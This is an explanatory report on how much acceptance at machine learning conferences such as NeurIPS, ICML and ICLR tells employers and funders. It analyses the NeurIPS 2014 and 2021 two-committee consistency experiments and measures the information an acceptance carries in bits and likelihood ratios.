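# How much machine learning conference acceptance tells employers and funders

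## How conference acceptance is decided and what it is used for

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data. Its researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, where other fields would use journals. The three most prestigious general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Researchers submit a finished paper, volunteers from the same field review it, and the organisers accept or reject it within a few months. Most accepted papers get a poster at the conference, and a few get a talk. Researchers can revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference.

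Authors also list acceptances on their CVs, and people choosing between researchers treat them as evidence of ability. Critics object that chance determines many of the outcomes. Some call acceptance a high-entropy signal, meaning roughly that the outcome is hard to predict with confidence, and conclude that important decisions should not depend on it.

The big conferences accept about a quarter of submissions. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of 9,122 in 2021, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* by that year's programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023). The later figures in the table come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026).

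| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 25.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 (main track) | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

*NeurIPS 2026* (2026), a news page from ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, reports 9,112 accepted items for NeurIPS 2026, up from 6,233 the year before. That count covers every track, including position papers and papers about datasets, so it isn't comparable to the main-track numbers above.

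An acceptance rate also depends on which papers are counted. At ICLR 2026, authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the organisers removed 779 more for breaking the rules. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 38.9% were accepted. The official rate of 27.4%, which includes the withdrawn and removed papers in the total, is the better measure of how hard it is to get a paper accepted, because authors tend to withdraw after seeing bad reviews. But it does not mean that a committee turned down nearly three in four papers.

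### One paper's way through NeurIPS

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of 6 May for full papers and scheduled decisions for 24 September, twenty weeks later. NeurIPS (2026) describes what happens in between in a handbook for authors and reviewers.

Reviewing is double-blind, so papers are submitted without names, and authors and reviewers are not supposed to know who the others are. Authors may still post a copy with their names on it online, so the rule depends partly on reviewers not looking for it. Reviewers bid on papers by marking the ones they would like to read, and a matching system on OpenReview, the web platform that hosts the process, uses those bids to assign papers. The system excludes reviewers with a declared conflict of interest, such as a recent employer or co-author in common. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs reduced the influence of bids because of evidence that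 some people were abusing them to arrange favourable reviews for one another.

Three or four reviewers then read the paper separately. (In 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews by the time authors saw their reviews.) Each reviewer writes comments, rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The two middle scores matter most because the line between acceptance and rejection falls between them. Both describe a "technically solid paper", but a 4 means the reasons to accept outweigh the reasons to reject, and a 3 means they do not. Two competent reviewers who agree on every fact about a paper can easily disagree about which reasons are stronger.

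Reviewers also rate their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. A 3 means "fairly confident", and its definition says that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. Reviewers are not required to read the supplementary material either. A paper can therefore be accepted without anyone on the committee having verified its proofs, so acceptance does not guarantee that the paper is correct.

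The reviews go to an area chair, the committee member who recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. NeurIPS asks area chairs to consider the comments and not only the scores, and to discount reviewers' confidence, which "may be more a measure of personality". Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a first summary with one of three messages: the paper will probably be rejected, it could be accepted if the authors can answer certain questions, or it is nearly certain to be accepted. According to the handbook, relatively few papers are likely to be in the last group.

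NeurIPS scheduled the release of reviews for 22 July and the start of the discussion for 27 July. Authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and can report new results, but they cannot upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. Reviewers read the reply, talk to the authors, and then talk privately with each other and the area chair. They may change their scores at any point in this process. The first-round rating is the score a reviewer gave before the reply, and the final rating is the score after the discussion. The difference matters for measuring disagreement, because reviewers give first-round ratings before they hear each other's opinions.

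The area chair then recommends a decision. Reviewers have no quota and may favour every paper they review or none, so senior area chairs have to keep standards consistent across thousands of papers. Each one oversees around ten area chairs and goes through their decisions with them, paying special attention to borderline papers and to cases where an area chair disagrees with the reviewers. Organisers call this calibration. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, discuss the hard cases with the senior area chairs and make the final decisions.

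Calibration can overturn the reviewers' recommendations. The NeurIPS chairs report that in 2025 some area chairs argued, often successfully, for papers that reviewers disliked, while others found serious problems after the authors' reply and got highly rated papers rejected. The handbook asks area chairs who want to overrule unanimous reviewers to write a justification as thorough as a full review, and says that such cases are rare.

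The 2021 conference needed more than 8,000 reviewers, 708 area chairs, 95 senior area chairs and four program chairs, all unpaid, to assess about 9,000 papers. Each area chair handled about thirteen papers on average. The program chairs can't read every paper, so for most submissions the decision depends on one area chair and the three or four reviewers the matching system happened to assign from the thousands available.

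The review process is also sometimes disrupted. During the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR restored all scores to what they were before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The organisers found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the repair had worked. This is decent evidence about the programme as a whole, but it can't show that any particular paper got the decision it would otherwise have had.

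### Who uses acceptances

The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel gives a first-hand account of how conference papers figure in graduate admissions in *Throwback Thursday*, a blog post he wrote in May 2021. When he published it in February 2026, he said he still mostly agreed with it. Raffel had just served for the first time on a graduate admissions committee, at the University of North Carolina, and many applicants already had several papers at top conferences. A professor has an understandable reason to prefer them, since a student who has published before may start publishing again soon after arriving. Raffel complains that applicants have noticed this preference and now think they must publish before they can begin the training that is supposed to teach them how to do it.

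He also says that the leadership at Google Brain, the research group where he used to work, emailed everyone after each round of decisions to congratulate them on the number of papers accepted. Faculty search committees, he says, count an applicant's papers and consider where they appeared, although letters of recommendation, citation counts and the quality of the papers also weigh heavily. What he calls the de facto ranking of computer science departments, which he doesn't name, uses only paper acceptances.

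Institutions still count their acceptances. In December 2026 the Munich Center for Machine Learning, or MCML (2026), announced that its researchers had 110 papers at NeurIPS, including 16 from workshops, the smaller meetings attached to the conference. ELLIS calculated that its members and students contributed to 13.0% of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2026, and described their presence at such conferences as a reflection of "individual excellence". Aarhus University's *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers* (2026) calls one department's thirteen acceptances a "major research milestone".

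This is publicity, however, which is weak evidence of how anyone hires. A university can boast of thirteen papers and still choose its professors by reading their work. The evidence about promotion and grants is even weaker. Raffel only imagines that tenure committees and funders use similar shortcuts, and says he has less experience there. His Google Brain emails show managers praising a count, but they don't show that managers used it to set anyone's pay or performance rating. Practice also varies between people doing the same job. Raffel himself has hired students who had no first-author publications.

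These users also want different things from an acceptance. An admissions committee has to predict how one applicant will do from perhaps two or three papers. A department ranking adds up hundreds of decisions, so much of the luck in them will cancel out. Acceptance could therefore be a good enough signal for rankings even if it is too weak for admissions. A funder might care mainly about whether a line of research is sound.

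### The argument for giving acceptance less weight

In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Whether a conference accepts a given paper is partly random.
2. Careers depend heavily on acceptances.
3. Careers should not depend heavily on something partly random.
4. So people who judge researchers should give acceptance less weight.

Critics seldom state the third step, and it does most of the work.

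Raffel divides submissions into three groups. He argues that any competent committee would reject the clearly bad papers and accept the clearly outstanding ones. He calls the rest the "messy middle", where a decision is close to a coin flip. This is his preferred explanation for why two independent NeurIPS committees often disagreed when they judged the same submissions in an experiment. He also thinks the problem reinforces itself, because authors who know about the coin flip submit more middling papers, and overloaded reviewers then read them less carefully. In his view, an acceptance now mostly means "this paper is not awful, and the authors got lucky". He advises anyone judging a researcher to read the papers.

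Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran that experiment as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they reanalyzed the data and reached a similar conclusion. They estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions peculiar to the individual reviewer. Reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, and that the community should put less emphasis on "top-tier conference publications" when it assesses individual researchers.

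Raffel's case rests on disagreement between committees, so it would weaken if they disagreed less than he thinks. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that even the part of the score on which reviewers agree may not track what makes a paper matter, an objection that closer agreement would not answer. They propose a milder remedy than Raffel does. They want clearer scoring criteria but warn against trying to remove subjectivity from reviewing.

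### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

Four terms help separate those two criticisms. Noise is variation in the verdicts on the same paper that comes from who reviewed it. Bias is error that pushes verdicts in the same direction whichever reviewers are assigned. Reliability is how closely two independent judgments of the same thing agree. It is usually given as a correlation, where 1 means that the judgments rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Validity is how well a judgment tracks what its user cares about, such as a paper's correctness, its influence or its author's future performance.

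Cortes and Lawrence give an example of how reliable decisions can still be bad and biased. If two committees both chose papers by the number of references they contain, they would agree on every paper, so their decisions would have no noise. The decisions would still be bad, because a long bibliography doesn't make a paper right or important, and they would be biased against work in young areas, where there is little to cite. A committee that tossed a coin for each paper would have no bias, but its decisions would be entirely noise.

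An experiment with two committees can measure noise, but not any bias that both committees share. The NeurIPS handbook tells area chairs that unfashionable subjects often don't get fair treatment, to the advantage of mainstream approaches. If reviewers everywhere have that preference, two committees will both reject the same unfashionable paper, and their agreement will look like quality control. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that, since committees will make mistakes anyway, some inconsistency may be welcome, because it gives a type of paper that most reviewers dislike a chance of being accepted somewhere.

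But low reliability does limit validity. If the noise in a judgment is unrelated to anything the user cares about, the correlation between that judgment and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the judgment's reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate with an author's later success at 0.7 at most, and the actual correlation may be much lower.

With these terms the argument splits into claims that evidence can bear on:

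- A second committee would reverse a large share of acceptances, and the share is growing, as Raffel believes.
- What remains after the noise is too little to change a sensible employer's mind about a candidate.
- The part on which reviewers agree has low validity for correctness, influence or future performance.
- A record of several acceptances is not much better than a single one, even though independent luck should partly average out.
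- Employers and funders really do lean on acceptances as heavily as the critics say.
- Something better is available at a price the user can pay.

Critics mostly attack the first claim, but the last may matter in more decisions. Raffel's alternative is to read the papers, which replaces three or four reviewers and an area chair with one reader, whose opinions are idiosyncratic in the same way. That reader may have more time per paper and a clearer idea of what the job requires. A committee with hundreds of applications usually has neither the time to read the papers nor an expert in every applicant's subject. If its members stop looking at acceptances, they will look at something else, quite possibly the name of the applicant's university.

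## What happens when two committees judge the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees of reviewers and area chairs and compared their decisions. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### How the experiments worked

NeurIPS, then called NIPS, received 1,678 submissions in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence randomly split the reviewers into two committees. They divided the area chairs by hand so that each committee had the expertise to cover the whole conference. Most papers went to one committee, but 170 randomly chosen papers went to both, and both committees reached a decision on 166 of them. Authors whose papers went to both knew about the experiment because they had to answer two sets of reviews. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it.

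*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, describes a slightly different design. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each duplicated paper, then divided these people at random between the two copies. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs, and nobody on either committee knew that the paper had been duplicated. This was an improvement on 2014, when the area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, though the reviewers didn't. When authors received their first reviews, 882 duplicated papers were still under consideration.

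The outcomes were as follows, with the two committees labelled A and B:

| | 2014: B accepted | 2014: B did not | 2021: B accepted | 2021: B did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 22 | 21 | 99 | 107 |
| A did not | 22 | 101 | 96 | 580 |

The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.

The next table shows the counts as percentages. The chance columns show the results expected if both committees accepted papers at random, at a rate of 25% for 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence's round figure) and 22.7% for 2021.

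| | 2014 | 2014 by chance | 2021 | 2021 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement: papers with different verdicts | 25.9% | 37.5% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accept precision: accepted papers that the other committee also accepts | 50.6% | 25% | 49.4% | 22.7% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepts | 17.5% | 25% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

### Agreement about papers and agreement about acceptances

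The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of the papers, yet a rerun would have replaced about half of the programme. Both committees rejected 580 of the 679 papers they agreed on. Any two committees that reject more than three papers in four will often agree, and these two would have agreed on 65% of the papers even if they had picked at random.

Someone reading a CV sees only acceptances, so the papers both committees rejected don't help that reader. The committees made 206 and 195 acceptances, 401 in total, and in 203 of those cases (50.6%) the other committee did not accept the paper.

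Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, gives the formula that connects the two figures. If *d* is the share of papers on which the committees disagree and *a* is their average acceptance rate, then

accept precision = 1 − *d* / (2*a*).

For 2021 this is 1 − 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or about 0.49. We divide by 2 because there are two lists of accepted papers, and each disagreement is a paper on only one of them. At a selective conference *a* is small, so even modest disagreement affects a large share of each list.

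The 2014 result seemed unremarkable to some people and shocking to others, depending on whether they were thinking of all submissions or only the accepted papers. Before seeing the data, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. The median forecast on SciCast, a public forecasting site, was around 30%. The actual figure, 25.9%, was in line with these predictions. But Eric Price, a theoretical computer scientist who attended the conference, reported that most people he talked to had expected about 30% of the *accepted* papers to change, which would mean disagreement on only about 15% of submissions.

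The tables also give the reliability of a single decision. If an acceptance counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the two committees' decisions correlate at 0.33 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. By the square-root rule, a single decision with a reliability of 0.35 can't correlate with any later outcome at more than about 0.6.

The reviewers' scores were more consistent than the decisions. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.586 in 2021. A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how far a paper was from the threshold, so two committees can give a paper nearly the same score and still reach opposite decisions. Discussion barely raised the 2021 correlation, which was already 0.575 before the reviewers talked to each other, as *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) points out.

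### How sure the "half" is

The first widely read interpretations of the 2014 experiment gave a worse figure than half. Price (2014), in *The NIPS Experiment*, argued that a rerun of the review would reject 57% of the accepted papers, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 75%. The machine learning researcher John Langford, writing in Communications of the ACM, put the figure at about 60%. He called it arbitrariness, defined as the probability that a second review would reject a paper that the first accepted, which equals one minus accept precision.

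Both figures were somewhat too high. Price knew there were 43 disagreements, but he didn't have the full table, so he assumed each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers, or 37 or 38 of them. They actually accepted 43 and 44. With the real counts, arbitrariness was 49%. Cortes and Lawrence say the higher acceptance rate for duplicated papers may have been luck, but they can't rule out that area chairs, who knew which papers these were, judged them a little more leniently.

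The corrected figure is still imprecise because it depends on only 43 or 44 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true accept precision in 2014 was between about 38% and 64%. The 2021 experiment was five times larger, and Huang's interval for it is 43% to 55%. Random selection would give 25% or less, so neither conference chose papers purely at random. It is much harder to tell whether the process changed between the two years, because the 2014 interval allows for a shift of ten percentage points in either direction.

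(Huang also warns about a coincidence that has confused readers. The figure 50.6% appears in accounts of both experiments, but in 2014 it is the share of acceptances that the other committee confirmed, and in 2021 it is the share that it did not.)

Langford observed that his 60% was much closer to the 78% that random decisions would produce than to zero. The corrected figures are a bit more favourable to the committees, which in both years got about a third of the way from chance to perfect consistency. Like Cortes and Lawrence, Langford did not treat perfect consistency as the goal, since a meaningless rule could achieve it.

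He also predicted that a more selective conference would almost certainly be more arbitrary. If a conference accepted a single paper, a second committee would very probably pick a different one.

### What the committees disagreed about

The 2021 results support Langford's prediction. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks, which NeurIPS calls orals and spotlights, and the other chose 25, with 3 in common. Random choices would have produced about one in common, so the committees agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

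Each committee also rejected more than half of the other's spotlights, 13 of 25 in one case and 13 of 23 in the other, or 54% overall. A second committee was therefore no more likely to accept a spotlight than an ordinary accepted paper. The sample is too small to rule out a real advantage, but the results give an employer little reason to treat a spotlight as much better evidence than a poster.

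A second committee would accept only 14.9% of rejected papers. This is lower than the share of accepted papers it would reject because the same 203 disagreements are spread over 1,363 non-acceptances instead of 401 acceptances. Both kinds of reversal were about a third less common than they would have been at random, so these figures don't show that committees recognise bad papers better than good ones.

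Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Area chairs could mark an acceptance as one that might move down, or a rejection as one that might move up. Disagreement falls from 23% to 16%, a drop of about three in ten, if such a paper counts as an agreement when the other committee's decision was just across the line between acceptance and rejection. The 16% isn't comparable with the 35% baseline, because the looser definition of agreement would also reduce disagreement between committees deciding at random.

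Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed area chairs and senior area chairs what the other committee had written and asked what they made of it. They received answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers:

- 48% of the responses said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement.
- 45% stood by their own committee's decision.
- 7% thought that the other committee had been right.

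People who answer such surveys may be more conscientious than average, and both committees answered for only 18 papers, but the responses suggest that the "noise" has several sources. Sometimes one committee was in a more generous mood, and sometimes experts disagreed about how much a contribution was worth. In other cases, one committee found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. This last kind of disagreement isn't a matter of taste, and a more careful reading could have prevented it. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of flaws they considered fatal.

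### Testing the messy middle

Raffel attributes results like these to his "messy middle", the papers whose acceptance is effectively random. Price proposed the same model in 2014 and noticed a problem with it that applies equally to the 2021 data.

The model has three unknowns: the share of papers that every committee would accept, the share that no committee would accept, and the chance of acceptance for the papers in between. A two-committee experiment supplies only two facts to determine them. In 2021 these were the average acceptance rate, 22.7%, and the share of papers that both committees accepted, 11.2%. Many different combinations therefore fit perfectly, including these three:

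| Always accepted | Never accepted | In between | Chance of acceptance for papers in between | Chance that a third committee accepts a paper both committees accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 46% | 49% | 49% |
| 5% | 44% | 51% | 35% | 64% |
| 9% | 0% | 91% | 15% | 85% |

An acceptance means very different things in the top and bottom rows. If no paper is a sure accept, committees reject the worse half of the submissions and give each of the rest a 50% chance. An acceptance then shows only that a paper was in the better half. If no paper is a sure reject, any committee would accept the same 9% or so of submissions, and each of the others has a 15% chance. In that case, every committee would want four in ten of the accepted papers.

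An employer would draw quite different conclusions from the two explanations, and the experiment can't determine which is true. Adding a third committee could, as the last column shows, but nobody has run that experiment. If the coin-toss explanation is right, papers accepted by both committees would do no better with a third than papers accepted by only one. If the other explanation is right, the third committee would accept 85% of the papers that both had accepted.

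François (2015), in *Arbitrariness of peer review*, ran a formal statistical comparison for 2014 and could not settle the question either. He fitted one model in which committees either reject a paper or flip a coin, and another that adds a small group of papers sure to be accepted. The data favoured the second model by a factor of 1.31, which he calls "barely worth mentioning". He used Langford's 60%, which is incorrect, but the correct figure would not have settled the comparison, because there would still be three unknowns, one more than the data can determine.

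François estimated that 56% of submissions met the basic standard, and suggested accepting about that many to eliminate the arbitrariness. That would work only if the coin-toss explanation is right. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened if NeurIPS had also accepted the rejected papers that area chairs had marked as possible acceptances. The committees would have beaten chance by 35%, the same as with the real decisions. This suggests that accepting more papers would not have brought the conference closer to a natural boundary between adequate and inadequate papers, although the change they examined stops well short of accepting half of the submissions.

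The table does count against a literal version of Raffel's hypothesis. If papers in the middle have a 50% chance of acceptance, almost no papers can be clear accepts. Even at the top of Huang's interval for accept precision, clear accepts would make up only about 2% of submissions, or a tenth of accepted papers. The group could be larger only if the chance in the middle were well below 50%. Raffel says "virtually" a coin flip, so he may not mean a 50% chance, but people who repeat the phrase usually seem to.

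The talks also make it harder to believe in a sizeable group of sure accepts. If 9% of the duplicated papers, or about 80, were outstanding, two committees choosing 29 and 25 papers for talks should have had more than 3 in common. Perhaps some papers are reliably good enough to accept without being anyone's favourite.

Papers may not fall into groups at all. Price also describes a "noisy scoring" model, which Jacob Abernethy suggested to him. Each paper has an underlying quality, each reviewer's score is that quality plus a random error, and the committee accepts the papers with the highest average scores. Price found that this model fits the 2014 result if the typical reviewer error is anywhere from one to four times the typical difference in quality between papers, a range too wide to be of much use.

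In the larger experiment, in 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. If those scores follow bell curves and each committee accepts its top 22.7%, the expected accept precision is about 51%, close to the observed 49.4%. This model doesn't have to assume that some papers are sure accepts, others are sure rejects and the rest are decided by coin flip. Its correlation also comes from the scores rather than from the decisions it is meant to explain. It is probably the best simple description of the data. On this view, a paper's chances rise smoothly with its quality, and the "messy middle" is the wide region around the acceptance line where an ordinary difference between reviewers is enough to change the result.

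### Problems with the measurements

Authors, rather than reviewers, probably caused some of the disagreement in the 2021 experiment. The organisers had asked authors to respond to each copy's reviews independently. Some authors told the organisers that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented only on that copy. The other copy then had a worse chance of acceptance for reasons unrelated to who reviewed it. This may also be why committees accepted only 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the other papers still under review. Nobody knows how much of the 23% disagreement comes from this.

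The withdrawn papers distort the figure in the other direction, because all 118 count as agreements although no committee decided on them. Huang calculates that without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. This figure is also fairer to compare with 2014, when the total excluded the four papers that dropped out. The two experiments then have almost the same disagreement rate, 25.9% in 2014 and 26.6% here, at the same acceptance rate of 26.2%. Excluding the withdrawals does not change accept precision, which depends only on papers that at least one committee accepted.

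Committees agreed somewhat more in a smaller experiment in another field. *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (Bast, 2018) describes how two committees of 12 people, matched for seniority, gender, region and subject, each reviewed every submission to one track of a European algorithms conference. According to the University of Freiburg, each committee accepted 11 of the 51 papers, and the conference accepted the 15 that at least one of them wanted. So both committees accepted 7 of the same papers, an accept precision of 64%. This fits Langford's guess that small, focused conferences might be less arbitrary. But with only 11 acceptances per committee, the result is also compatible with an accept precision of 50%.

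No machine learning conference appears to have repeated the experiment since 2021, and submissions to NeurIPS have more than doubled since then. In October 2026, Huang still listed the two NeurIPS trials as the only direct measurements. Recent experiments on reviewers have addressed other questions. At ICML 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers who were allowed to use language models with reviewers who were not, and NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* tests different kinds of guidance for reviewers who use them. Figures more recent than the NeurIPS trials, such as Arbuzov and colleagues' estimate that a rerun of ICLR 2027 would again accept 47% of the accepted papers, come from models fitted to published scores, not from a second committee.

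## How much information an acceptance carries

A second NeurIPS committee would have accepted 49% of the papers that the first one accepted, and 15% of the others. So an acceptance carries some information, but these percentages don't show how much. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, measures the amount in bits. The critics' word "entropy" also comes from this field.

### Entropy and what remains after the verdict

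The entropy of an outcome is the average uncertainty about it before anyone knows the result. If the outcome X has possible values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for an event with two possible outcomes. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits because heads is usually the right guess, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

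Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and an observer calls out the result but gets it wrong one time in ten. Anyone who hears "heads" can be 90% sure of heads, so some uncertainty remains. Its average over the possible reports y is the conditional entropy:

H(X | Y) = Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y).

Here it is 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which the report reduced the uncertainty:

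I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The report therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the coin. The figure is this low, even though the observer is right nine times in ten, because the listener doesn't know which reports are wrong. An observer who was always right would provide the full bit, and one who guessed without looking would provide nothing.

All three observers call "heads" half of the time, so their reports have the same entropy, 1 bit. This is why "high-entropy signal" is ambiguous. Imagine a conference where half of the submissions are good, and compare three ways of judging them:

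| Committee | Entropy of the verdict | Uncertainty left about whether the paper is good | Information about whether it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts exactly the good half | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Tosses a coin for each paper | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

The perfect committee's verdicts and the coin's have equally high entropy. The only low-entropy verdict in the table is useless, because a signal can't carry more information than its entropy. High entropy is therefore not a defect in itself. The critics must mean that conditional entropy is high, so that a lot of uncertainty about a paper's quality remains once the verdict is known. Raffel avoids the ambiguity by calling acceptance a "noisy signal".

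Nobody appears to have published a measurement of that remaining uncertainty for conference verdicts, although researchers have applied related tools to peer review. *Seasonal Entropy, Diversity and Inequality Measures of Submitted and Accepted Papers Distributions* (2019) calculates the entropy of the timing of submissions and acceptances at two journals. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) uses mutual information to set reviewers' pay. Reviewers earn more when their reports carry more information about a colleague's report. Distorting a report without knowing the colleague's can only reduce that information, so honest reports earn the most. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) is closer to the question here because it compares conferences with more and less informative reviews, but it ranks the reviews by informativeness instead of measuring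 their information in bits.

### One verdict as evidence about another

The figures in bits and the likelihood ratios from here on were calculated for this report. Most are based on the table of decisions that Beygelzimer and colleagues published for the 882 papers judged twice in 2021.

The two committees issued 1,764 verdicts, of which 401, or 22.7%, were acceptances. The entropy of a verdict is therefore

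−0.227 log₂ 0.227 − 0.773 log₂ 0.773 ≈ 0.77 bits.

This is the uncertainty about the second committee's verdict for someone who knows only the acceptance rate. Learning the first committee's verdict changes it as follows:

| First committee's verdict | How often | Chance that the second committee accepts | Uncertainty about the second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 22.7% | 49.4% | 1.00 bits |
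| Not accepted | 77.3% | 14.9% | 0.61 bits |
| Weighted average | | 22.7% | 0.70 bits |

Knowing one committee's decision on a paper reduces the average uncertainty about the other committee's decision from 0.773 to 0.696 bits, a drop of about 0.077 bits, or a tenth.

Leaving out the 118 withdrawn papers reduces the figure to 0.066 bits, and the 2014 experiment gives 0.073. Sampling error is larger than any of these differences. Huang's interval of 43% to 55% for accept precision in 2021 corresponds to a range of about 0.045 to 0.11 bits.

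In the first row of the table, an acceptance increases the uncertainty about the second verdict from 0.77 bits to the maximum of 1. Before the acceptance, the second committee was likely to reject the paper, and afterwards the odds are about even. The acceptance is still useful to anyone choosing between papers, because the chance of a second acceptance has more than doubled.

Relative entropy captures this better because it measures how far news moves a forecast, whether towards certainty or away from it. By that measure, an acceptance carries 0.24 bits and a non-acceptance only 0.03, and their weighted average is again 0.077. People who read CVs see acceptances and hardly ever see rejections, so 0.24 is the more relevant number for them.

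#### The same result as odds

The same evidence is easier to use as a likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that a second committee would accept the paper. The first committee accepted 49.4% of the papers that the second accepted and 14.9% of those that the second did not. (These percentages match the table because the calculation pools both committees.) The likelihood ratio is therefore 49.4% divided by 14.9%, or about 3.3, for an acceptance and 50.6% divided by 85.1%, or about 0.6, for a non-acceptance.

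Before the decision, the chance is 22.7%, or odds of 0.29 to 1. An acceptance multiplies the odds by about 3.3, to 0.98 to 1, which raises the chance to 49%. A non-acceptance multiplies them by about 0.6, to 0.175 to 1, which lowers the chance to 15%. If withdrawn papers are excluded, an acceptance multiplies the odds by only 2.7, while the multiplier for a rejection is almost unchanged at 0.62.

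The multiplier applies more widely than the resulting percentage. Someone who had good reason to give a paper a 50% chance should raise that to about 77% after an acceptance, and someone who started at 10% should go to about 27%. These figures are approximate because the multiplier may differ in a stronger or weaker pool of papers. They also assume that the reasons for the earlier estimate are independent of whatever impressed the first committee.

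A factor of 3.3 is modest evidence (a coin toss would give 1), but it comes from an unflattering test.

### From the second verdict to shared quality

The test makes the first committee look worse than it should because the second committee's decisions, which it is judged on predicting, are also noisy. An employer doesn't care what a second committee would have decided on a particular day in 2021. A better target is shared quality, the part of a paper's score that its reviewers have in common, though nobody can observe it directly and estimating it requires a model.

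The bell-curve model that fitted the 2021 decisions is good enough to estimate how much information an acceptance carries. In this model, the correlation of 0.586 between the two committees' average scores means that 58.6% of the variation in those scores comes from shared quality and the rest is noise.

Call this reliability *r*. The information that a committee's average score carries about shared quality is then

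I = ½ log₂ (1 / (1 − *r*)) = ½ log₂ (1 / 0.414) ≈ 0.64 bits.

The formula follows from how much the score narrows the range of plausible values for shared quality. In suitable units, a reader's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1 before seeing the score and √0.414, or 0.64, afterwards. Halving the standard deviation would provide exactly one bit of information, so the score provides somewhat less than one bit.

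The accept-or-reject label has no equally simple formula. The calculation finds the chance that a committee would accept a paper at each level of shared quality, then converts that chance into an entropy. The average over all papers is 0.50 bits. The verdict's entropy is 0.77 bits when shared quality is unknown, so the label carries about 0.27 bits about shared quality.

The 0.50 bits are the best available measure of the noise that critics complain about. If the model is right, someone who knew a paper's shared quality exactly would still face about 65% of the original uncertainty about the NeurIPS verdict, because the verdict also depends on which reviewers the paper drew. The other third or so of the uncertainty comes from differences in shared quality.

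The model also explains why 0.27 is so much larger than 0.077. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing a paper's shared quality exactly gives 0.27 bits about the second committee's verdict. The first verdict is only a noisy indication of shared quality, so it has to give less. In other words, noise enters twice when one verdict predicts another, and only once when a verdict indicates shared quality. The model's estimates for both comparisons are:

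| What the reader knows | Information about shared quality | Information about the second committee's result of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's average score | 0.64 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Accept-or-reject label | 0.27 bits | 0.087 bits |

The bottom right figure corresponds to the model's accept precision of 51%. It is slightly higher than the 0.077 bits from the real decisions, but the difference is within sampling error.

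A separately built model gives nearly the same result. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) also assumes bell curves, but fits the noise in reviews to the 2014 score correlation of 0.55. Its simulated conference would accept 50.5% of its accepted papers again. The model wasn't fitted to this share, called accept precision, so the comparison is a real test, though a fairly easy one, since two similar correlations were bound to give similar answers.

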